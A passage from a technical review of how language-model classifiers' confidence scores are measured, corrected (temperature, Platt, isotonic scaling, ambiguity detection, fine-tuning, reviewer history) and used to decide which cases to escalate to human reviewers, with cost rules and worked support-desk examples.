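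In the Amazon study, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values on a set of film reviews, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. The first threshold rejected 205 answers (23.6%) and left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next threshold also rejected a block of answers that all had the same value, so reaching at least 98% accuracy meant rejecting 345 answers (39.7%), which left an accuracy of 98.7%.

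Going by these figures, the first threshold kept about 664 answers, of which 14 were wrong. Removing one of those errors would have raised accuracy to 98%. But the next threshold removed 140 answers that all had the same stated confidence, and about 133 of them were right.

The operator could escalate a random part of that block instead. About 5% of the 140 answers were wrong, compared with 2.1% of all the answers kept, so removing 25 of them at random would bring the expected accuracy to 98% and the total rejected to about 26%. The operator could then control how many cases people see, but random selection can't pick out the errors within the block, and it treats cases with identical scores differently.

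Sampled agreement has the same defect, but worse. With two labels and five answers, the majority can only have three, four or five votes. In the grading study, all five answers agreed in 89.5% of cases. The strictest threshold therefore automates about nine cases in ten, and if more than 10% of those are wrong, no threshold can meet a 10% error limit. At that limit, the average coverage of sampled agreement was below 0.5% on all three data sets, for both small and large models. For the large models on the short science answers, stated confidence reached 31.0% coverage and token probability 19.8%.

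Asking for more decimal places doesn't help. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimals, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tested.

Token probabilities take many more values, but in the two models that exposed them, 65% to 94% were above 0.99. Sun and colleagues tried thresholds about 0.005 apart, which was too coarse to separate most of these cases. With GPT-4o-mini, they could automate only 0% to 5% of cases at a 5% error limit. After temperature scaling, they could automate 63% to 75%, even though the order of the cases had not changed.

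An operator can get the same coverage by setting the threshold on the exact probability. The simplest way to keep that precision is to store the gap between the raw scores. A system that rounds to two decimals records both 0.998 and 0.9998 as 1.00, but the corresponding gaps are 6.2 and 8.5.

Token probabilities can also make stated confidence less coarse. When a model writes "95", it gives some probability to other digits in each position, and the Amazon study replaces each digit with its average under those probabilities. Suppose the first digit has a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 8, and the second is certain to be 5. The first digit then averages 8.7, and the confidence becomes 87 + 5 = 92.

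This method turned the eight values for film reviews into 630, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. That is much better than 39.7%, but no better than the 26% expected from escalating part of the block at random. Average AUROC across the four data sets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main benefit was having more thresholds to choose from.

Sun and colleagues got even finer control by querying each model ten times per case, either with paraphrases of the question or with ten narrower questions, and combining the results with a formula fitted to labelled examples. With the narrower questions, the median number of distinct values rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group with the same value shrank from 58% of cases to 3%. But ranking improved in only four of the 25 combinations with the narrower questions, and in nine with paraphrases. The gains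 were mostly in weaker models, and the method sometimes made strong ones worse. Ten times as many queries is hard to justify for a finer choice of thresholds, especially when escalating a random selection of the cases that share a value requires no extra queries.

### Straight lines between thresholds

Researchers often plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected and summarise the curve by the area under it. A score that takes only a few distinct values gives only a few points, so researchers have to decide how to connect them. A straight line between two points suggests that accuracy could be improved gradually, but there are no thresholds between those points.

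Joining the points with straight lines distorts the area under the curve most after the strictest threshold. By convention, accuracy is 1 when a system has rejected everything, so the line rises from the last real point to 1. In Gupta's test, GPT-4o-mini gave the same confidence for every answer and had an accuracy of 45.9%, so the line runs from 0.459 to 1 and the area under it is about 0.73. A stepwise curve stays at the last accuracy the operator can get, so its area is 0.459.

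In the Amazon study, switching from straight lines to steps moved sampled agreement from first to last among the five methods. Its area fell from 0.808 to 0.683, not far above the 0.652 for random scores. Token probability stayed at 0.723 because its points are so close together that the choice makes no difference.

The same error seems to affect some of Sun and colleagues' evidence that stated confidence ranks cases well. They plotted precision (the share of cases above a threshold that are positive) against the share of all positive cases that the threshold catches. GPT-5-nano stated the same confidence for every case, so its confidence can't rank them. The area under the curve for a constant score should equal the share of cases that are positive, which was between 0.62 and 0.66 in the three data sets. But the reported areas are 0.812, 0.830 and 0.811, which are exactly the areas under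 a straight line from a precision of 1 down to that share.

A constant score therefore gets 0.50 on their adjusted scale, where 0 means random and 1 means perfect. They describe the weakest result, 0.41, as moderately above chance, although it is below 0.50.

Strong models' areas under the curve of about 0.97 leave little room for this kind of inflation. But these areas measure how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones, which depends heavily on whether the model's labels are right. A model that labels cases accurately would do well even if it stated 95% confidence every time. These results are therefore compatible with Bentegeac and colleagues' finding that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly.

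### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Operators can always read token probabilities from models whose weights are public, but access to them in commercial models has narrowed. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The rule limits token probabilities to answers without reasoning, where they are probably most informative. The same rule applies to the temperature setting, so operators can't adjust the randomness when they sample repeated answers with reasoning.

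Turning reasoning off may not be enough to get log probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported that both models returned an empty list of log probabilities, but only when the developer also required the answer to follow a fixed format, as many classifiers do.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores both fields that ask for log probabilities. Most unsupported fields produce no error message, so a program moved from OpenAI to Claude may keep running without its confidence scores. The interface also returns only one answer per request, so sampling ten answers takes ten requests.

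Google made log probabilities available for Gemini and later withdrew them for newer models. Dong (2025) announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. The feature still worked with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

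The support company could therefore read a token probability of 99.8% from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, or from an open model. With GPT-6 Astra, the company would have to ask for a stated confidence or pay for repeated answers.

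## Experiments that correct the probability

A company that doesn't trust a token probability of 99.8% can rescale it, train a second model to recognise ambiguous messages, or fine-tune the classifier. It can also ignore the probability and look up how its own reviewers decided similar messages.

### Temperature scaling

In a two-label task, temperature scaling divides the gap between the raw scores, *g*, by a fitted number *T*, so the probability of the chosen label becomes

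p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

The gap for the cancellation message is 6.2. At a temperature of 2, it shrinks to 3.1, and the probability of Billing falls from 99.8% to 95.7%. At a temperature of 3, the gap is 2.1 and the probability is 88.8%. Lowering the probability to 55%, the share of trained agents who would choose Billing, would take a temperature of about 31.

An operator who has only the probabilities can make the same correction. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1 is equivalent to dividing the raw scores by *T*. This fails if the software has rounded the probability to exactly 1, because 1 stays 1 at every temperature.

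Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. The idea became the usual correction for neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that it was surprisingly effective on most of the image and document data sets tested.

To choose *T*, the operator collects cases with known labels and picks the value with the lowest average log loss. Suppose a classifier gives 99.8% to its label on 1,000 messages and gets 800 of them right. Its average loss is 1.24. A temperature of about 4.5 turns every 99.8% into 80% and gives the lowest average loss, 0.50.

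Only one number, the temperature, has to be fitted, so a small labelled set can be enough, but it has to include some cases the model gets wrong. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the model gets every case in the set right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. Fitting the temperature then pushes every probability towards 1. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of messages has a 13% chance of making no errors on a set of 100. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

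In a two-label task, temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same. For any positive *T*, cases with a larger gap get a higher probability, and cases with the same gap get the same probability. If the classifier gives 99.8% to both the cancellation message and "Please send me a copy of my March invoice", both get 95.7% at a temperature of 2. Escalating everything below 80% at a temperature of 3 selects the same messages as escalating everything below 98.5% without correction. The corrected probability is easier for the operator to compare with the costs of errors and reviews.

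With three or more labels, temperature scaling still preserves the order of the labels within a case, but it can change the order of cases ranked by top probability. Take one case with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and another with 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51, so the second case now ranks above the first. This is a side effect of the arithmetic, and here the change is in the wrong direction because the second case has a close rival label.

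### Majority labels or individual votes

The temperature depends on which labels the operator fits it to. Majority labels give a temperature that is too low for contested cases, as the theory of calibration targets predicts. Tao and colleagues measured this effect on ChaosNLI, using half of its 3,113 cases to fit each correction and the other half to test it. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percent, against the label of a randomly drawn annotator.

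| Correction | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| One temperature, majority labels | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| A temperature for each case, majority labels | 11.36 | 13.09 |
| One temperature, all votes | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| One temperature, one random vote per case | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| One temperature, smoothed majority labels | 4.16 | 2.65 |

One vote per case works as well as 100 because the average log loss over randomly drawn votes has the same expected value as the loss over the full distribution. So a company could have each of about 1,500 messages labelled once, by an agent picked at random. Having five agents label every message and keeping only the majority label would cost five times as much and give a worse temperature.

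Using a separate temperature for each case, which could in principle lower the probability only where people disagree, did slightly worse in this test than using a single temperature. A small model predicted each temperature from features of the raw scores, such as the gap between the top two. Tao and colleagues explain that those features reflect the language model's own uncertainty, which is only weakly related to disagreement among annotators.

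The smoothing method in the last row doesn't need individual votes. It measures how far the model's probability for the majority label falls below 1 on average, treats that shortfall as an estimate of disagreement, and spreads it evenly over all the labels. The method would fail on a classifier that always gives the majority label a probability of 0.998. The shortfall would be 0.002, the target for the majority label would be 0.999, and the fitted temperature would be 0.9, which would make the classifier even more certain. The method probably did well on ChaosNLI because both models often gave the majority label a low probability.

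Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared the two kinds of fitting on small language models and image classifiers. On ChaosNLI, the temperature that best matched the human votes was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to single labels. On photographs, where people disagree less, it was about 1.3 times as high. The language result probably exaggerates the effect of the labels, because Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote-matching temperature on ChaosNLI itself, which consists largely of hard cases. Tao and colleagues used the same cases for both fits.

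Fitting a temperature, even to individual votes, can't separate the contested messages from the rest. If the classifier gives every message 0.998, and agents split 60 to 40 on half of them and agree on the others, the best temperature gives every message 0.80. This is the same calibrated but useless score as in the earlier example.

The corrected probability also goes out of date without warning. If a faulty software release raises the share of contested messages from 50% to 80%, a randomly chosen agent will agree with only 68% of the labels, but the corrected probability will still be 0.80. The operator can discover the drop in agreement only by collecting new labels.

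### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one. If *g* is now the raw score for Billing minus the raw score for Cancellation, the corrected probability is

p(Billing) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × g + b)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which *b* is 0. The shift *b* corrects a model that favours one label. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, a message labelled Billing at 99.8% falls to 89.2%, while one labelled Cancellation at 99.8% falls only to 98.4%. Platt scaling can thus give different probabilities to two messages that had the same confidence, if their labels differ. It can also reverse a label when the gap is small. But the cancellation message and the invoice request both have the label Billing and the same gap, so they still get the same probability.

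Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score must never get a lower corrected probability. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it as the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. The program sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group is more accurate.

In the ten invented cases used earlier to compare calibration and ranking, the answers in ascending order of Score A are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, and then right six times. The program merges the third and fourth cases, so the corrected score is 0 for the two lowest-scoring cases, 0.5 for the next two, and 1 for the top six. Score A had eight different values and the corrected score has three, which leaves an operator three thresholds to choose from instead of eight.

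The correction now gives every case with a score of 0.99 or more a probability of exactly 1, based on six right answers. If the cancellation message had a score of 99.8%, the correction would raise it to 100%. A larger labelled set would make a probability of exactly 1 less likely, since one error among the highest scores is enough to bring the top step below 1. But the steps would still give some cases with different scores the same probability, and the correction can never separate cases that have the same score.

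Both methods need more labels than temperature scaling. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) gives 20% to 50% of the size of the training set as typical. This range is hard to apply to a ready-made language model, because its users have no training set of their own. Extra flexibility also doesn't fix a poor choice of labels. In the artificial data that Tao and colleagues generated, Platt scaling fitted to majority labels left an error of 9.70% against a random annotator, about the same as temperature scaling. Isotonic regression fitted to single labels lost at least as much as temperature scaling in all six of Dogah's language tests.

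Platt scaling can also become less accurate when the mix of labels changes, because *b* partly reflects how common each label was when the operator fitted it. If a price rise doubles the number of cancellations, the old value of *b* will be wrong for both labels.

### Predicting ambiguity separately

All three corrections use only the classifier's scores, so separating the cancellation message from the invoice request requires other information. A second model that estimates whether an input is ambiguous could provide it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos built one for question answering in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*.

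The aim of these experiments was to predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. Uncertainty scores do this much better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, where a model may give either of two acceptable answers. Performance is measured by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting answers by their uncertainty score is no better than rejecting them at random, and 1 if every wrong answer is rejected before any correct one. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy (the spread of meanings among sampled answers) scored 0.54 on clear questions and 0.30 on ambiguous ones.

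A small network first estimates the probability *â* that the question is ambiguous. The researchers then used it in two ways:

- **Gated experts.** Two networks learn to predict errors from the uncertainty scores, with one meant for clear questions and the other for ambiguous ones. The final prediction is (1 − *â*) times the output of the first plus *â* times the output of the second.
- **Rejection score.** A single network gives the answer a score *ĉ*, and the system rejects answers with the highest values of R = −*ĉ* + λ*â*, where λ sets how much ambiguity counts. (The paper calls *ĉ* an error score, but the training objective makes it higher for right answers.)

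The experiments covered five models and three sets of questions. AmbigQA has 10,036 training questions, which humans labeled for ambiguity, and TriviaQA has 61,888, which a Qwen model labeled. NatConfQA has only 234 training questions, all yes-or-no, and their ambiguity comes from conflicting evidence. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions and uncertainty scores | No ambiguity estimate | Gated experts | Rejection score |
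|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.562 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.813 |
| NatConfQA, semantic entropy | 0.086 | 0.533 | −0.545 |
| NatConfQA, all six scores | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.534 |

The gains are large when the system uses a single score but small when it uses all six. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA with all six scores, the gated experts raised the ratio only from 0.632 to 0.633. The NatConfQA figures are very weak evidence because they rest on eight wrong answers among 100 test questions. The researchers also tuned their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used to report results, which probably inflates those results.

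Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the estimated ambiguity raised the ratio for mutual information, one of the weakest scores, from 0.204 to 0.568, while gating with the ambiguity labels themselves gave 0.196. The paper suggests that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that the estimate, though trained to reproduce those labels, also contains other information about which answers are wrong.

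Ambiguity was hard to predict. The network's AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.65 on NatConfQA. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, each uncertainty score alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, while the model's internal activations gave 0.71 to 0.73. If the estimates for ambiguous and clear cases follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.73, catching 80% of the ambiguous cases would require escalating about half of the clear ones.

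An operator who wants people to see ambiguous cases faces a further problem, because these systems predict errors and any acceptable answer to an ambiguous question counts as right. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can refer to all 256 levels or to the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. With semantic entropy alone, the predicted chance of error was 73.8%. Adding the ambiguity estimate cut it to 0.0%, so the system would have accepted the answer without review. The support company would need to set a threshold on the ambiguity estimate itself, which was 0.53 for this question and 0.44 for a clear question about how many lines a sonnet has.

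The method needs labels for whether each answer is right and whether each question is ambiguous. Ten thousand ambiguity labels is a lot to collect for a company that has never recorded them. Each experiment used the same type of question for training and testing, so the results don't show how well an ambiguity detector works after the data change.

### Fine-tuning with ambiguity directions

Nikas and colleagues changed the language model itself, with a method called DART. It starts from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are ambiguous. "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or to other people, and adding "to each other" removes the ambiguity. They ran 907 such pairs through a model, recorded its internal activations, and subtracted the average for the clear sentences from the average for the ambiguous ones. They did this separately for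 four types of ambiguity, which gave four directions in the space of activations.

Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, improved calibration only sporadically. It made a model more likely to call an input ambiguous, even when the input was clear. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the unsteered model gave the right year and reported no ambiguity. With steering, it called the question slightly ambiguous and invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama born in 1965. It still chose the right year, but its stated confidence fell from 5 to 4 out of 5.

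DART uses the directions during training instead. For each training question, the loss is

L = (1 − λ) × log loss + λ × (change in activations outside the ambiguity directions)²

Here λ is the model's current probability for the right answer. When λ is low, training mostly teaches the model the answer, and when λ is high, it mostly keeps the activations from changing except along the ambiguity directions. Training updates only a small set of added weights, using a common technique called LoRA.

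The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on 5,000 AmbigQA questions and tested it on 5,036 others. They measured smoothed expected calibration error and the word overlap (F1) between the model's answers and the accepted ones.

| Method | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
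| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 92% of the total reduction in calibration error. The ambiguity directions did better than random ones, so they contribute something, but the answers were somewhat worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. On a measure that combines calibration with usefulness for decisions, DART and ordinary fine-tuning were practically equal, at 0.778 and 0.777.

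The main tests used MMLU and TruthfulQA, multiple-choice sets where most questions have one right answer. Even on AmbigQA, an answer counted as right if it exactly matched any accepted answer. The results therefore show that the model's confidence came closer to its chance of being right, but not that it fell more on ambiguous questions than on clear ones or came closer to how people's answers divide. Nikas and colleagues caution that good results with DART don't prove that the directions represent ambiguity.

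DART needs access to the model's weights, the sentence pairs, and about 5,000 labelled examples of the task. In one test on different data, the weights trained on MMLU also improved calibration on TruthfulQA without further training. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression also reduced the calibration error substantially without changing the answers, so a company should probably try those first. Combining them with DART often helped a little more.

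### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A more direct approach is to train the model on its own record of right and wrong answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open models and examined what the models had learned. They asked each model multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and recorded the probability it assigned to each correct option. They then trained added weights and a small readout to predict that probability before the model answered.

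Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics kept out of the training data. The two figures come from different ways of reading confidence, a written percentage before training and the trained readout after, so the large apparent improvement may not be due to training alone.

The predictions followed accuracy for questions close to the training data, but for more distant questions they followed what the researchers call output consistency. This measure is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly. With two labels, a probability of 99.8% on one label gives a consistency of 0.98, whether or not that label is right.

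With Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the model's predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with its actual accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency on an arithmetic test that used a type of sum closely related to those in training. On a medical test that used specialties missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model strongly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions to which it reliably gave the same wrong answer. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy on many questions was much lower.

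When the researchers tested the models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine questions, the models' predictions switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency. The same would happen to the support company's classifier if customers began to write about "Harbour", the new add-on. Its trained confidence would mostly reflect how concentrated its own probabilities were, so a token probability of 99.8% would again produce a high confidence.

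The models trained on about 100,000 questions each for medicine and arithmetic and about 10,000 for general science, which they went through eight times. They learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later, so a company with a few hundred labelled messages would probably get a model that mostly follows consistency. Every question had one right answer. Training on the labels of randomly chosen agents might teach a model which familiar kinds of message divide people, but the experiments didn't test this.

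### Using reviewers' past decisions

The last method bases confidence on how clinicians decided similar cases and does not use the model's probability. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used it in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*. GPT-5-mini was given the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and labeled whether each of 780 treatment changes began a new "line" of therapy, which matters for comparing patients in studies. Clinicians had already labeled all 780 changes, and the model was wrong on 56.

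The method first groups the decisions into patterns, according to whether drugs were switched, added, removed or repeated. Applied to support messages, one pattern might be "mentions both a cancellation and a charge". Suppose reviewers have decided 20 such messages, 11 as Billing and 9 as Cancellation, and the model labelled all 20 Billing. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Estimate how often reviewers choose Billing in this pattern, adding one imaginary decision for each label: (11 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 0.545.
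2. Take the remainder, 0.455, as the starting estimate that a Billing label is wrong.
3. Combine it with the model's record, giving the starting estimate the weight of four decisions: (9 + 4 × 0.455) / (20 + 4) = 0.45.

The confidence in Billing is therefore 0.55, whatever the token probability was. For a pattern such as "asks for a copy of an invoice", where reviewers have confirmed Billing 20 times out of 20, the same steps give 0.99. Rescaling can't separate the two cases this way. A pattern with no past decisions starts at 0.5.

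For a patient with several changes of treatment, the method multiplies the confidences, and clinicians review the patients with the lowest results first. Oni and colleagues simulated this on 100 random groups of 100 patients. They measured what share of each group clinicians had to review so that no more than 5% of all the patients had at least one wrong decision and were left unreviewed.

| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed |
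|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence of the model | 62.2% |
| Past decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The expected calibration error was 0.058 for the method and 0.278 for the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was of little use because 96% of the values were at least 8 out of 10. A low value mostly indicated that the patient had a long treatment history.

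The model's errors clustered in treatment patterns that clinicians didn't always classify the same way. When a patient moved to a different class of drug, clinicians counted a new line of treatment in 99.4% of 488 cases, and the model made three errors. When a patient stopped and then resumed a certain pair of drugs, clinicians counted a new line in 8 of 17 cases, and the model made eight errors. Patients could have resumed the drugs after a planned break or because the cancer had returned, and the records often didn't include the reason.

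These contested patterns are not quite the same as ambiguous cases. Each case had one reference decision, so the study doesn't show whether two clinicians would have disagreed about the same patient. A pattern with mixed decisions could also combine two kinds of clear case. The method splits a pattern when a detail such as a long gap in treatment affects the decisions, but only if the data contain that detail. Free text is much harder to group than drug records. If the company's software grouped the cancellation message with ordinary billing questions, the message would get a confidence of 0.99.

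All the groups in the simulation came from the same 136 patients, so consistent results across groups don't show that the results would hold for new patients. The only model-based score in the comparison was stated confidence, which often ranks cases poorly.

The method can start without labels because each review adds to its evidence. On the full set of patients, it reached the 5% target after 63 reviews. It also handles new kinds of case well, since they start at 0.5 and go to a person.

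Changing the rule for a familiar kind of case is more dangerous. Suppose the company moves invoice requests to a different label. Five corrections from reviewers would lower the confidence for Billing below 0.80, but while it is at 0.99, the system would send none of these messages to a reviewer. To catch the errors, the company would have to keep checking a random sample of the messages the system labels with high confidence.

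## Rules for when to escalate, and tests of them

To decide which cases to escalate, an operator with an accurate probability still needs to know what reviews and errors cost, and how often the reviewers are right.

### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs the support company $2 and a wrong label costs it $100. If a label is right with probability p, automating the message costs 100 × (1 − p) dollars on average. A review is cheaper when that amount exceeds $2, which happens when p is below 0.98. The general rule is to escalate when

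p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

Gupta's threshold of 0.80 follows from the same rule, with losses of 1 and 5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that if the probabilities are accurate, no other threshold has a lower expected loss.

A message whose label has a probability of 99.8% passes the 98% threshold, and the company expects it to cost 20 cents in errors. But if the labels of such messages are right only 70% of the time, each message costs $30 on average. On 1,000 of them, the company would lose $30,000 instead of the $200 it expected, while reviewing them all would have cost $2,000.

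DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the probabilities always raises the expected cost. Overstating every probability by some amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. Here the bias is 0.998 − 0.70 = 0.298, so the company in effect automates every message with a true probability above 0.98 − 0.298 = 0.682. It could compensate by adding the bias to the threshold, but the new threshold would be 1.278, which no probability can reach. The company would then have to review every message, which is the right policy if the labels are wrong 30% of the time.

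### Reviewers who make mistakes

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer errs at rate e, escalating a case costs the review plus e times the cost of an error, and the threshold falls by e:

p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error) − e

If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the company's threshold drops from 98% to 93%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the rule for when reviews are free, which is to escalate whenever the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right.

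This matters most where people disagree, because e is highest there. The cancellation message splits agents 55 to 45. If the right label is whatever the agent who ends up with the case would choose, the model's label, Billing, is right 55% of the time. A randomly chosen reviewer agrees with that agent with a probability of 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so e is 0.495 and the threshold falls to 0.485. A reviewer with the same information is therefore wrong more often than the model, and reviewing the message costs $51.50 on average, compared with $45 for automating it.

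Escalating an ambiguous case is worthwhile only if the reviewer can do something the classifier can't. If the reviewer asks the customer what they want, which takes $6 of working time, and is still wrong 2% of the time, the expected cost is $8. If the reviewer is a supervisor whose ruling counts as right by definition, the reviewer's error rate e is 0, the escalation threshold goes back to 98%, and a message with a probability of 55% clearly needs a ruling.

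So the cases most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth reviewing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would cause and what the review costs. The practical gain is uncertain. When reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking by all of these factors did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one of the paper's measures and better on another. The second result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

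The error rate also depends on what reviewers see. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites a finding that explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not. A reviewer who sees "Billing, 99.8%" next to the cancellation message may confirm the label without checking it.

The cost of a review also varies. When reviewers are limited, each escalated case makes later ones wait, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of escalating depend on the state of the queue. If a long queue adds $3 in delay costs to each $2 review, the threshold falls from 98% to 95% until the queue clears.

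### Two thresholds instead of one

The two possible errors may have different costs. Suppose wrongly filing a message under Billing costs $100, because the customer is charged again, but wrongly filing it under Cancellation costs only $20. If a review costs $2, the software should file a message under Billing when the probability of Billing is 98% or more, and under Cancellation when the probability of Cancellation is 90% or more, which means the probability of Billing is 10% or less. People review the messages in between.

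Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study such review bands for operators who have a fixed review budget and no estimate of costs. If the aim is to get as many labels right as possible, reviewing a case with probability p prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the budget should go to the cases closest to an even split. (Their formal objective counts only true positives. Labelling everything positive would maximise that without any review, so the result about even splits needs the total number of correct labels as the objective, an alternative they mention in a footnote.)

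The added benefit of review shrinks as the band widens. In the main simulation, half of the 10,000 scores cluster near 0 and half near 1, and the scores imply an error rate of 11.8% without review. Reviewing the 20% of cases closest to 0.5 would reduce it to about 7.0%, and reviewing the next 20% would reduce it to about 4.1%.

Those calculations assume perfect reviewers and perfectly calibrated scores. Muric and Minton also applied the method to a real system that matches records, and estimated an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. But they had no correct labels for the pairs, so they computed the errors from the system's own probabilities. If the system assigned a probability of 99.8% to pairs it matched correctly only 70% of the time, the calculation would count 0.2% of them as errors instead of 30%. The result therefore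 shows that the procedure can run on real scores, but not that it sends the right cases to reviewers.

### Models that decide for themselves when to escalate

An operator can also leave the decision to the model by asking it whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models from four families make this choice. The tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. The right answer was what actually happened.

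Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction with a one-sentence explanation. The prompt usually included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Each condition, such as a range of credit scores, had 250 cases, or 50 when the model could reason at length.

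All the models escalated less as accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how often they escalated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of the cases, which they call its implicit threshold. The cost rule converts that threshold into a ratio of costs. For instance, a threshold of 92% is right if an error costs 1 / (1 − 0.92) = 12.5 times as much as a review.

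| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

If the fitted line is right, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate most cases even if its predictions were never wrong. Size doesn't predict the threshold, since the larger model is more cautious in the Qwen family and less cautious in the GPT-5 family. These prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt would get a very different division of work between software and people.

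The researchers then removed the accuracy figure to infer the models' implicit estimates of their own accuracy. Rather than ask for a confidence, they took the escalation rate without the figure and looked up which accuracy figure had produced the same rate when one was present. These estimates were higher than actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

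Averaging across conditions hid much of the error. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition on toxic comments.

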